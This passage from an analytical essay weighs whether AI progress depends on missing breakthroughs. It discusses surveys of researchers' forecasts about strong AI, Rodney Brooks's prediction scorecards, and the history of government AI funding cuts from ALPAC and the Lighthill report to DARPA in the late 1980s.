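Naam admits there is less experimental data than he would like. His evidence about parallel agents is also about adding more copies of the same model, whereas a better model might have ideas that no number of copies of the old one would. This is a considerable gap in his case because models have been improving quickly.

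Economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors found a similar pattern in human research. The number of researchers needed to double the density of computer chips has grown more than eighteenfold since the early 1970s, a result cited in The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*. Chips kept improving because the industry kept adding researchers. If output were proportional to their number, a doubling that takes two years with today's workforce would take 36 years with the workforce of the early 1970s.

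So the finding can support either side. It suggests that the missing discoveries may be harder than those already made, but it also shows that a field can keep up its pace by adding enough researchers, and AI can supply them cheaply. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds that the field must be able to use all that effort at once. For example, ten thousand agents are little help if they all have to wait for the same training run.

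Two estimates of AI's effect at Anthropic give a rough idea of how much such waiting could matter. In informal polls, staff guessed that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, while METR estimated that the company as a whole was working about twice as fast. If both figures were right, and AI sped up one part of the work twelvefold and left the rest unchanged, that part would originally have taken about 55% of the time. Doing it instantly would then make the whole only 2.2 times as fast. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, and AI may soon take over some of the remaining work, so 2.2 is not a firm limit. But the calculation shows why large gains for individuals can produce only a moderate gain for a company.

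### Checking a proof and testing a learning system

Success in mathematics may also be a poor guide to success in AI research. Alpöge wrote the Riemann proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. A small program called the kernel checks every step against the axioms of logic, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. An agent can therefore try hundreds of bad ideas and quickly discard them. Lean can't check whether a new concept is worth having, but for the Riemann hypothesis, people had agreed long ago on what they wanted to prove.

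No program can certify in this way that a new learning method works. Somebody has to train a model with it and see what the model can do. Where that test is quick, Claude already outperforms skilled people. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small model. In April 2026 the best of them made it about 52 times faster, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

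But a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, as the experiment on supervision showed, and a large training run can take months and be very expensive. Continual learning could take even longer to test, because researchers would need to see whether a system keeps learning over a long period without losing what it knew.

Tests that used little compute were enough to show that the transformer worked. AI agents could screen thousands of ideas on small models and reserve large training runs for the best few. The large runs would then limit how quickly developers confirm a discovery, but not necessarily how quickly someone thinks of it.

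### What would settle the matter

One good test would be whether AI can repeat a past discovery. Researchers could train a capable model only on text from before 2014, when attention came into use for translation, and ask it to improve the language networks of that time using 2017 hardware. If it invented something like the transformer without hints, it would be very hard to argue that machines cannot make conceptual leaps. A failure would prove less, because the model would have far less text to learn from than today's models.

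A new discovery would be more convincing. Suppose AI agents chose a problem such as continual learning, proposed a method that nobody had suggested, and showed that it gave large models an ability that more computation had not. One such case could be luck, but after several, sceptics could no longer assume that breakthroughs would take as long as they do when people make them. The sceptics' position would be stronger if AI laboratories kept getting faster at easily checked tasks for several more years while people still supplied every new method. To tell these outcomes apart, companies would have to record whether a person or an AI first proposed each idea, as well as which of them wrote the code or led the task.

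## How many researchers agreed, and how their forecasts fared

The sceptics quoted so far are few and mostly famous, so we can't infer from them what the whole field believed. Surveys are better evidence, but most included questions about when strong AI would arrive, and only a few covered what it still needed or whether it was worth pursuing.

### When researchers expected strong AI

In the table below, the 1972 figures come from Muehlhauser, and the 2006 vote and Müller and Bostrom's own poll come from their *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The 2026 figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments. AAAI is the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main American society. "Even chance" gives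 the year by which respondents typically thought success was as likely as not.

| Survey | Who answered | What they had to date | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Michie, 1972 | 67 British and American computer scientists | Computers with adult human intelligence | 27% within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, 42% later |
| AI@50 conference, 2006 | 123 people at the conference | Machines that simulate every aspect of human intelligence | 19% within 50 years, 41% later, 41% never |
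| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 of 549 people | A machine that does most professions as well as a typical person | Even chance by 2040 |
| Oren Etzioni, 2016 | 80 of 193 AAAI Fellows | Superintelligence | 7.5% in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% later, 25% never |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 authors of conference papers | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | Even chance by 2061 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 authors | The same | Even chance by 2060 |
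| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 authors | The same | Even chance by 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI experts and superforecasters | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median expert 2050, median superforecaster 2047, assuming it comes this century |

In 1972 the people who expected to wait more than 50 years were the largest group, but not a majority. (Müller and Bostrom reprint lower percentages for the same poll. Theirs add up to only 62 and look like numbers of people.)

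The most sceptical result is from AI@50, which marked the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop. All the workshop's living participants attended, along with many other prominent researchers. But the survey question closely followed the wording of the Dartmouth proposal, and "every other aspect of human intelligence" might include being bored or falling in love. Someone could therefore answer "never" and still expect a machine that solves any problem a person can.

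Müller and Bostrom, two philosophers, asked four groups by what year there would be an even chance of high-level machine intelligence. The largest group, 72 people who had attended conferences on AGI, gave a median of 2040. The median was 2050 among the 29 who replied from a list of the hundred most cited authors in AI. A third group had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI at which Dreyfus was a keynote speaker. Many of them were critical of claims that progress would be easy, yet their median was 2048, only eight years later than that of the AGI enthusiasts.

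Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, presented his poll as a reply to Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence. He added the last two answers and concluded that 92.5% of the Fellows thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. But "more than 25 years" from 2016 only means after 2041. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave strong AI an even chance by 2040 and thought superintelligence would probably take longer. The two polls' answers are quite compatible, although people have cited them for opposite conclusions.

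AI Impacts' typical date for machines doing every task moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. The shift is hard to interpret because answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. AI Impacts randomly assigned some people a different question, about when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. They gave an even chance of this by 2116, 69 years later than the date for every task. A machine that could do every task could do every occupation, so the answers should be close. Evidently many researchers had no settled forecast, and the wording influenced their answers.

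Only about one in seven of those invited to AI Impacts' 2023 survey replied. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, who led the paper on autonomous agents, complains that AI Impacts also left out the main AI ethics conferences.

With these caveats, the typical researcher of the past 15 years seems to have expected strong AI around the middle of the century. That is "not soon" for most purposes, but much sooner than the centuries Rodney Brooks predicted.

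### What they thought was missing

These dates don't show how many people accepted the breakthroughs argument, because someone can expect a long wait without thinking that any ideas are missing. In another vote at AI@50, which bears more directly on the argument, only 5 of 89 people thought we already understood the brain's basic mental steps well enough to simulate human thought on a machine, and 19 thought we never would.

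Müller and Bostrom asked people which approaches might contribute most to strong AI, and let them choose as many as they liked from a list. About a third (32.5%) chose methods that were "currently completely unknown", which is a central premise of the breakthroughs argument. Yet Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave. Although the sample is small, this suggests that people who expected unknown methods to matter did not forecast much later dates because of it.

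In 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers who work on language processing. IFLScience's *A Third of AI Researchers Think AI Could Cause Catastrophic Outcomes* reports that 57% agreed that recent research had moved towards AGI. Only 17% thought that scaling up existing techniques would solve practically any important problem in their field, but on average respondents guessed that 47% of their colleagues thought so.

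### The AAAI survey of 2025

The most quoted figure for scepticism comes from a survey that AAAI (2025) ran for a report by 24 experienced researchers on the future of the field. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked or studied mainly in universities and about a fifth were students.

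The 76% figure covers only people who chose to answer the AGI questions, since respondents could pick which of the report's 17 themes to answer questions about. About 55% answered those on reasoning, 31% those on AI with a physical body, and 36% those in *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter that Brooks chaired and that includes a warning about self-selection. If the share who answered the AGI questions was in that range, about 150 to 260 people answered them, and 110 to 200 of those doubted scaling. News reports often attributed the view to 76% of all 475 respondents, which would be about 360 people.

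Researchers can doubt that scaling alone will produce AGI and still expect AGI. Hassabis would bet against scaling alone, yet he expects AGI within ten years. Treating doubt about scaling as doubt about AGI is the bigger mistake. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* is an example, because a path can be right but incomplete.

Suppose a researcher gives scaling a 20% chance of producing AGI within ten years. She also thinks that if scaling fails, there is a 40% chance that somebody will find the missing idea and build the system in the same ten years. Her overall chance of AGI is

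20% + (80% × 40%) = 52%.

She would tell AAAI that scaling is unlikely to work, and would also think AGI slightly more likely than not within a decade.

A survey from University College London asked more directly about AGI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports that 51% of 4,260 researchers polled in mid-2024 agreed that AGI was inevitable, 24% disagreed and the rest were neutral. The survey didn't define AGI or specify a date, so someone who expected it in 2300 could agree. But it would be odd for half the field to call AGI inevitable if three quarters of the field thought it was out of reach.

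### Whether they wanted it

The claim that researchers found strong AI undesirable has weaker support. In AAAI's survey, 77% of respondents prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over directly pursuing AGI, while 23% put AGI first. Respondents who ranked AGI second may still have wanted it.

In the same survey, 70% opposed halting research aimed at AGI until there were ways to make such systems fully safe and controllable. If the same people answered both questions, at least 47% gave AGI second priority and also opposed a halt. The Decoder adds that 82% thought AGI developed by private companies should be under public control. The typical respondent therefore seems to have wanted work on AGI to continue, carefully and under public control.

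O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents were similarly divided about how fast to develop AI. Tech Brew (2025) reports that four in ten opposed developing it as quickly as possible and 29% were in favour. Those who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely to favour speed.

The fears researchers report also depend on how they are asked. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that respondents in 2023 each received one of several versions of a question about the chance of human extinction or a similar catastrophe, and that the median answer was 5% or 10% in every version. O'Donovan and colleagues instead asked people to name their single biggest worry about AI. Only about 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use and 5% named hype. These results are compatible, because a person can give a catastrophe a 5% chance and still worry more about fraud and fake news, which are already happening.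 In Michie's earlier survey, about half of those who answered called the risk of an eventual machine takeover negligible, while most of the others called it substantial.

### Old forecasts against outcomes

Michie's 1972 poll is the only large one old enough to score. Strong AI did not exist in 1992, so the 27% who expected it within 20 years were wrong. It is very hard to argue that it existed by 2022, so the 32% who expected it in 20 to 50 years were almost certainly wrong too. The pessimists were right, although their answer covered every date from 2023 onwards.

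People often conclude from such failures that forecasters always put strong AI about 20 years away, and that we should therefore discount anyone who says it is near. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found some support for the first claim. Of the 95 dated predictions of human-level AI they analysed, more than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. They also reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts traced that second result to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

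Muehlhauser found another reason for caution in a later version of the collection. About 70% of the 65 forecasts he examined came from three sources. Five came from the first AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. A pattern in the forecasts may therefore reflect who the collectors knew more than how researchers forecast.

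He also concluded that the record of false alarms is shorter than people think. The main period of hype about strong AI ran from 1956 to about 1973. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about selling expert systems, and its promoters seldom promised human-level machines. If that is right, strong AI had one wave of badly wrong forecasts from leading scientists such as Simon and Minsky, followed by a long quiet spell, which is much weaker evidence than a regular cycle would be.

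Muehlhauser guessed that if he had read about AI at the time for fewer than 15 hours, mostly work by optimists, he might well have believed them. After more than 40 hours, he would probably have ended up closer to the view of Claude Shannon, who wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. Shannon's forecast of the timing has held up well so far. In the same article, he warned that technological forecasts are usually too conservative, because people assume linear progress when it is exponential.

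### Brooks's scorecards

Brooks has made his scepticism unusually easy to check. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to score them every New Year's Day until 2050, when he would be 95. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year.

Brooks's forecasts about self-driving cars did well against those of the optimists. Several manufacturers had promised self-driving cars by about 2020 or 2021 and did not deliver them by then. But Brooks also predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major American city would take passengers between arbitrary points, even within a limited area, before 2032. Waymo opened its San Francisco service to the public in June 2024. Brooks has stressed that remote staff still help cars that get into difficulty. If the service counts as driverless despite that help, his date was about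 eight years too late.

His best prediction about AI, made in 2018, was that a generally accepted "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that somebody would already have published papers about it. He later identified it as large language models, which became a public sensation in 2023 and are based on the transformer paper of 2017. The word "beyond" is debatable, since language models are deep learning, but he correctly expected that the key idea was already in print and that the field would take years to recognize its importance.

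Other predictions are still open. Brooks thought no AI system would have an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse, with each day different from the last, before 2030. Such an existence is close to what Hassabis means by continual learning. Brooks also expected no robot as intelligent and attentive as a dog before 2048.

Predictions of the form "no earlier than 2048" make a sceptic's record look better than it is, because each year in which nothing happens looks like another success and a late arrival can't show that the date was too early. If the robot dog arrives in 2090, Brooks will have been right, but anyone who took 2048 as Brooks's best guess will have been badly misled.

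### Forecasts of the past few years

Cautious forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress on questions with short deadlines. In the summer and autumn of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups underestimated how fast language models would improve on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, the superforecasters by more. The experts had given AI an 8.6% chance of the gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad that it achieved in July 2025, and the superforecasters had given it 2.3% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

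The institute's newer panel also seems to have been too cautious, though one early success can't prove a forecast for 2040 wrong. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem are two of these seven famous problems in mathematics. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and Claude, with Alpöge guiding the approach, proved the Riemann hypothesis that November. Under the simple waiting model, a 60% chance over 15 years implies only about a 6% chance in the first year.

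Optimists' short-term forecasts have been more accurate, but not perfect. Epoch AI checked forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, most of them fairly junior and recruited through a newsletter and social media. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The table compares their median forecasts with what had happened by the end of 2025.

| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
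|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
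| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasts were good on test scores but much worse on their consequences. Even this hopeful group expected only about half the revenue the companies went on to earn, and about three times as much public concern as there was.

Epoch AI also compared people who expected strong AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The first group forecast faster progress on the tests. The second group's forecasts were slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be chance. So we can't judge whose date for strong AI is right from the accuracy of one year's forecasts. Two people can agree on next year's scores and still expect strong AI decades apart, because they disagree about how much the tests leave out.

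### Wrong dates and wrong ingredients

Forecasters can be wrong about when strong AI will come, what it will take, or both. Errors about what it will take get less attention, but they matter more for the breakthroughs argument.

Müller and Bostrom's respondents are the best test because they answered just as deep learning was taking off. When asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level AI, 48% chose cognitive science, the most popular answer. Neural networks got 40%, faster hardware 37% and large datasets 36%. These three are the main ingredients of today's leading systems, yet most respondents left each of them out. Their date of 2040 for human-level AI may still turn out to be reasonable, or even too late. People can get the date about right by guessing from the general pace of progress, even if they don't know where the progress will come from.

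Of the AAAI respondents who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% thought human-level reasoning would require at least half of a system's techniques to be symbolic. That now looks doubtful, because trained neural networks found the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs, and hardly anyone programmed rules of reasoning into them. A defender of the claim could count the symbolic programs that checked the proofs among the system's techniques, and could add that the same networks still reason badly about some simple things.

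The chapter on ethics and safety in the same report describes a similar surprise. By its account, most AI researchers five years earlier would have laughed at the idea of guiding a leading system by telling it in plain English to answer as a peaceful and wise person would.

It is too early to judge the forecast of the 76% who doubted scaling, and the judgment may depend on what they meant by "current approaches". OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024, while AAAI's panel was still at work, and developers have since largely been scaling up reinforcement learning on written reasoning. If that was already a current approach, scaling it has produced results that few of the 76% can have expected. If it was new, the doubters were right that the older methods needed an addition, and that addition had arrived before AAAI published their answers.

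## How doubt affected government funding, 1966 to 1993

For AI's first three decades, governments paid for most of the research, and the American military was the largest funder, so doubt among officials could harm the field more than doubt among researchers. Histories of AI commonly attribute four funding cuts to scepticism: those to American machine translation after 1966, British AI after 1973, American AI in the 1970s, and American AI again from 1987. It is less clear that officials made these cuts because they thought fundamental ideas were missing, since they also faced broken promises and politicians who wanted practical results.

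### ALPAC and machine translation

By 1963 the US Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had funded research on machine translation, mostly from Russian, for about a decade. They asked for advice from the National Academy of Sciences, which set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) in April 1964. Its chairman, John Pierce of Bell Labs, had questioned Minsky's optimism at the 1961 panel. *ALPAC*, a retrospective by Hutchins (1996), notes that two other members had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it.

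ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) recognised two good reasons for an agency to fund such work. It could be challenging research relevant to the agency's mission, or it could promise early savings or better performance. The committee decided that the agencies had mostly funded the work for the second reason, so it judged the work by that standard.

By that standard the case for machine translation was weak. The government spent only about 13 million dollars a year on translation of every kind, and it had no shortage of translators. One federal service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. It charged 16 dollars per 1,000 English words and delivered 50 pages in 15 days. The Air Force ran a machine system whose output people then corrected, which cost 36 dollars per 1,000 Russian words and took 109 days for an average document. (Russian has no articles,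 so a translation usually has more words than the original, and the real difference in price was somewhat smaller.)

Uncorrected machine translation saved money but took longer to read. One system's translation of an article on space biology turned guinea pigs into "the maritime piglets". ALPAC calculated that human translation was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers, assuming that uncorrected output took twice as long to read. That assumption is open to question, because physics readers in another test in the same report were only 21% slower, although their comprehension was also 29% lower. Using the 21% figure would raise the break-even point to about 95 readers.

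The committee also heard a version of the breakthroughs argument from Victor Yngve, who led MIT's translation project. He was convinced that fully automatic translation would come one day, but he wrote that it needed "considerable basic knowledge" that nobody yet had, and that no one knew how soon they would get it.

ALPAC took this as a reason to fund the science of language and to stop expecting useful translation from it. Some of the Academy's advisers feared that the agencies would take the report as a reason to stop funding both, so Pierce added a request for 2.5 to 3 million dollars a year for computational linguistics, at four or five centres. This was more than the government's average spending on machine translation and related subjects, which the committee put at about 20 million dollars over ten years, or 2 million a year.

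The agencies paid more attention to the criticism. Hutchins writes that the report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years, and that interest in the subject became "almost shameful". Nelson (1967), in a news article for *Science*, found only a few American institutions still working on it.

But the decline had started before ALPAC reported. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962, and Harvard's ended in 1964. Georgetown's project, which the committee criticised most directly, had received no money since 1963. Two others outlasted the report, at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. Hutchins also thinks the agencies had spent only 12 to 13 million dollars on American machine translation research, because the larger figure included computer equipment and work on other subjects.

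### Lighthill's three categories

Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research. Its head, Brian Flowers, wanted an outsider's opinion, so he asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge famous for his work on fluids. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers.

Lighthill (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence*, sorted the field by what each kind of work was for.

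- **Category A, advanced automation,** aims to replace people at a particular job, such as reading printed characters or working out a molecule's structure.
- **Category B, building robots,** imitates human abilities, such as coordinating hand and eye or solving everyday problems, without doing a useful job. Lighthill's "robots" included programs that only played games or solved puzzles. He also called this category a bridge, because its defenders said it supplied ideas to the other two.
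- **Category C, computer-based study of the central nervous system,** builds models to test theories in psychology and neurobiology.

He thought categories A and C had achieved respectable results, though fewer than people had hoped. He objected to category B because it had no clear purpose of its own. Only its contributions to A and C could justify it, and he found these small.

He also thought general methods had failed. They ran into the combinatorial explosion, and the programs that worked did so because people had put in detailed human knowledge of a narrow subject. In chess, people wrote the formula that scored each position, and the computer contributed mainly speed. He concluded that a general-purpose program, the field's long-term goal, "seems as remote as ever".

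Terry Winograd's SHRDLU was the most awkward case for Lighthill. This MIT program discussed coloured blocks on a simulated table in ordinary English, and it had made some researchers hopeful again. Lighthill admired it, but pointed out that it needed a large computer just to hold a slow conversation about a few blocks. He correctly expected the combinatorial explosion to defeat any attempt to extend the method to a much wider subject. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, reports that Winograd later described the famous conversation as carefully scripted, and said the program had never worked reliably even within its small world.

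The report made no costed recommendations. Lighthill only predicted that category B would lose prestige and then money, and that the field would split as A and C moved closer to engineering and biology. But a prediction that funding will fall can easily become a reason to cut it when its readers decide the budget. The council published the report in 1973 without his comments on particular British research. The published volume, *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), also included four replies. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, the government then ended support for AI research in all but two universities.

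Lighthill may not have caused that decision. Communications of the ACM's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* states that the council commissioned him to justify cutting funding for Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, Britain's most important centre for AI. Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) says more mildly that he received "quite a strong steer" about what the council expected him to find. Both accounts rely on research by the historian Jon Agar. Lighthill probably needed little steering, since he had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. But if the council already wanted to cut Michie's funding, Lighthill's doubts about general intelligence mostly gave it a respectable reason to do so.

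### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy wrote the best-known reply, *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He thought Lighthill had overlooked the subject altogether, since none of the three categories covered AI's main scientific work, the study of information and problem solving "independently of applications and independently of its realization in animals or humans".

His reason was that how to solve a problem depends more on the problem than on who solves it. Chess seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. Researchers can therefore study looking ahead for its own sake, without building a product or modeling the brain.

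On this view, a toy problem is a useful experiment. Lighthill had written that a chess program's knowledge lay in its scoring formula. The first people to write chess programs had thought so too, but they found by experiment that choosing which moves to examine mattered more, because a program that blundered had usually never examined the right line of play.

McCarthy also disputed one of Lighthill's comparisons. Lighthill had praised an automatic landing system for aircraft, built by conventional engineers, whose failure rate was below one in ten million. McCarthy replied that the system received radio signals giving its exact position and could count on a straight, empty runway. He argued that an aircraft that had to find a dirt strip and avoid the cows and potholes on it would need AI.

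McCarthy partly agreed that the field had deserved the attack. He thought much work suffered from the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which researchers make a computer do something new and publish the result without explaining how the program works or what others can learn from it. Other researchers had invented general schemes for intelligence and predicted in print what computers would achieve with them and when. "Regrettably they were mistaken", McCarthy wrote, and he asked them to express their hopes more cautiously. He judged that AI had been "only moderately successful". He had bet £250 that chess programs would play better than a good amateur by 1978, and he lost.

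Despite their tone, McCarthy and Lighthill agreed that general intelligence was not close. A few months earlier, McCarthy had told DARPA that it might take 500 years. They disagreed about what a funder should do when ideas are missing. McCarthy wanted to pay people to look for them directly, while Lighthill expected more from people working on practical or biological problems. The breakthroughs argument can't settle this disagreement, because a committee that accepted it could still either raise or cut the budget.

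### The Mansfield Amendment and DARPA

In the 1960s ARPA, as DARPA was then called, reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world put together. Most of the money went to MIT and Stanford, without competitive review or any commitment to particular results. In *An Interview with John McCarthy* (Aspray, 1989), McCarthy said that he went to Washington as rarely as possible, preferring to "get the money by mail order", and that once he had it the agency never tried to influence how he used it.

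During the Vietnam War, many people thought the military had too much power over universities, and in 1969 Congress passed Senator Mike Mansfield's amendment barring the Defense Department from funding research without a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function. Communications of the ACM dates the ban on such work at ARPA to 1973, but McCarthy remembered the agency becoming "increasingly short range" from about 1970, so the pressure evidently began earlier.

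Officials started asking researchers what they would do for the agency in the next two years. They also claimed to have abolished robotics, because it was about production and the agency wanted "things that go bang". McCarthy's laboratory continued its robotics work anyway. The research institute SRI, which had built the robot Shakey, suffered more, and McCarthy thought the agency had "clobbered" a good start. Robert Fano of MIT told Aspray that by the mid-1970s the agency had also become less generous to graduate students, although it had once seen supporting them as one of the main purposes of its funding.

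These changes did not depend on a belief that strong AI was far off. The amendment applied equally to physics and chemistry, and an AI project with a clear military use could still get funding. McCarthy also doubted that the changes went as deep as they sounded. He said that the agency's official doctrines had fluctuated much more than the work it paid for, and that the researchers it supported were a more stable group than its officials.

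### Whether there was a first winter

According to the usual story, the Lighthill report and DARPA's new rules began a first AI winter that lasted from about 1973 or 1974 until about 1980. But Nils Nilsson, who worked on Shakey at SRI and later wrote a history of the field, remembered the decade from 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes" in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes. He grants that the Mansfield Amendment and Lighthill caused difficulties for basic research, but says that the promise of important applications kept up overall funding from government and industry. Nilsson's institute was among those that suffered most, so he had no obvious reason to play down the cuts.

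Communications of the ACM reports membership figures that support Nilsson. The main American computing society's special interest group on AI grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by the middle of 1978, during what should have been the worst years of the AI winter. About a thousand people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977.

These figures measure how many people were interested in AI, not how much grant money they received, and a field can grow while funding per researcher falls. But they make a general collapse hard to believe. More likely, the cuts fell on a few famous laboratories, whose staff and students later described the period in speeches and memoirs, while AI spread to many other universities.

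The pursuit of strong AI may still have had its own winter. Nilsson wrote in 1995 that during the 1970s the field had turned from general problem solvers to expert programs, partly because building general systems was "very hard". Doubt probably contributed to this shift, though the doubters were researchers who had tried to build such systems. Funders who wanted applications also encouraged it, and it is hard to say how much each influence mattered.

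### How the money came back

In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, a pioneer of expert systems who co-founded three companies in the field, led a very successful campaign to present the project as a threat to the United States. He warned that Japan would overtake America in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles, unless the government invested heavily in expert systems.

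Britain responded with the Alvey programme, which restored the funding the government had cut after Lighthill's report. DARPA started its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and promised Congress direct military uses, with a self-driving vehicle as a test case. Strategic Computing cost about a billion dollars over ten years, the Fifth Generation project about 400 million dollars, and Alvey about 350 million pounds, some of it from industry. All three also paid for much besides AI, such as new chips and faster computers.

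According to Communications of the ACM, Strategic Computing was based on the assumption that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use once hardware improved. This was nearly the opposite of the breakthroughs argument. The governments spent the money even though Minsky and Schank were saying publicly in 1984 that major advances still needed new ideas.

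This is hard to explain if governments had been following the breakthroughs argument in the 1970s, because nobody had since found McCarthy's missing ideas. The main differences by 1983 were that a few expert systems had proved useful and Japan looked like a dangerous competitor.

### The warning of 1984

In 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale introduced a panel on "The Dark Ages of AI" at the annual meeting of the American AI association, which was beginning to feel like a trade show. He spoke of a "deep unease" among colleagues who had been in the field for more than a few years. They feared that excessive expectations would end in disaster.

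McDermott described a worst case five years ahead. Strategic Computing would collapse because its vehicles failed to move, the Japanese government would give up, every start-up would fail, and large companies would lose interest. Nobody could get money for anything connected with AI, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He said some people were calling this the "AI winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists thought might follow an atomic war. He considered this outcome unlikely, but asked his colleagues to help prevent it by disciplining themselves and educating the public.

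McDermott feared that disappointment would bring on a winter, whatever the state of the science. Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, had said two years earlier that when money was hard to get, researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". Muehlhauser quotes the remark from a *Fortune* article. If Winston was right, sceptical funders had helped to produce the inflated promises that later disappointed them.

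### Schwartz at DARPA

Jacob Schwartz, a New York University mathematician who had already written an encyclopedia article on the limits of AI, took over DARPA's computing office in 1987 and cut spending on AI sharply. He thought expert systems succeeded because of clever programming for narrow subjects, and that researchers had not found general principles by which a machine could organise knowledge for itself. He compared funding research to surfing, in which you wait for a strong wave and ride it, and he did not think AI was the next wave.

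Of the four cuts, this one is the most closely connected to the breakthroughs argument. If a field lacks ideas, paying for bigger systems is unlikely to supply them, and an agency may do better to spend its money elsewhere until someone has one. But this reasoning counts mainly against large engineering projects and is much weaker against basic research, which is cheap and might produce the missing ideas.

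There is some evidence that DARPA's decisions followed that distinction. At the end of 1987 the agency abandoned its self-driving land vehicle, the flagship of Strategic Computing. Yet when Aspray interviewed McCarthy in March 1989, DARPA was still paying for almost all of his small group's work on formal reasoning, which was far from any application. One well-connected group is thin evidence, though, and others may have done much worse.

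McCarthy complained in that interview that the office's last two directors, Schwartz and his predecessor, Saul Amarel, had been "the most troublesome". But Amarel was an AI researcher himself, so disbelief in AI can hardly have been the only source of the trouble.

Communications of the ACM gives several other reasons for the retreat. Work on speech recognition had gone well, but other parts of Strategic Computing had disappointed. The Reagan administration was cutting budgets, and DARPA's leaders had become more interested in high-performance computing for numerical work.

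The commercial market was failing too. Companies had bought expert systems to rely less on scarce specialists, but then needed new specialists to maintain them. By 1989 the computer maker DEC, whose system was the most famous success, had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. The Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 without producing the intelligent computers promised, and Strategic Computing ended the following year. By then McDermott's worst case had largely come true, slightly later than he had projected.

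### What the funders were acting on

| Cut | Missing ideas | Broken promises | Demand for useful results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation, 1966 | The committee's reason for continuing basic research | Ten years of work without usable translations | The committee's main test |
| British AI, 1973 | Part of the case against general-purpose programs | Prominent in the report | Lighthill's own preference |
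| DARPA, 1970s | No clear role | A minor role at most | Required by law |
| DARPA from 1987 | Important to Schwartz | Self-driving vehicles and expert systems | Money moved towards numerical computing |

Only the demand for useful results clearly mattered in all four cases. The belief that ideas were missing most clearly influenced the last case, whereas in 1966 the committee used it to ask for funding. Broken promises also mattered a good deal, mostly because they made it easy to argue that useful results were not coming.

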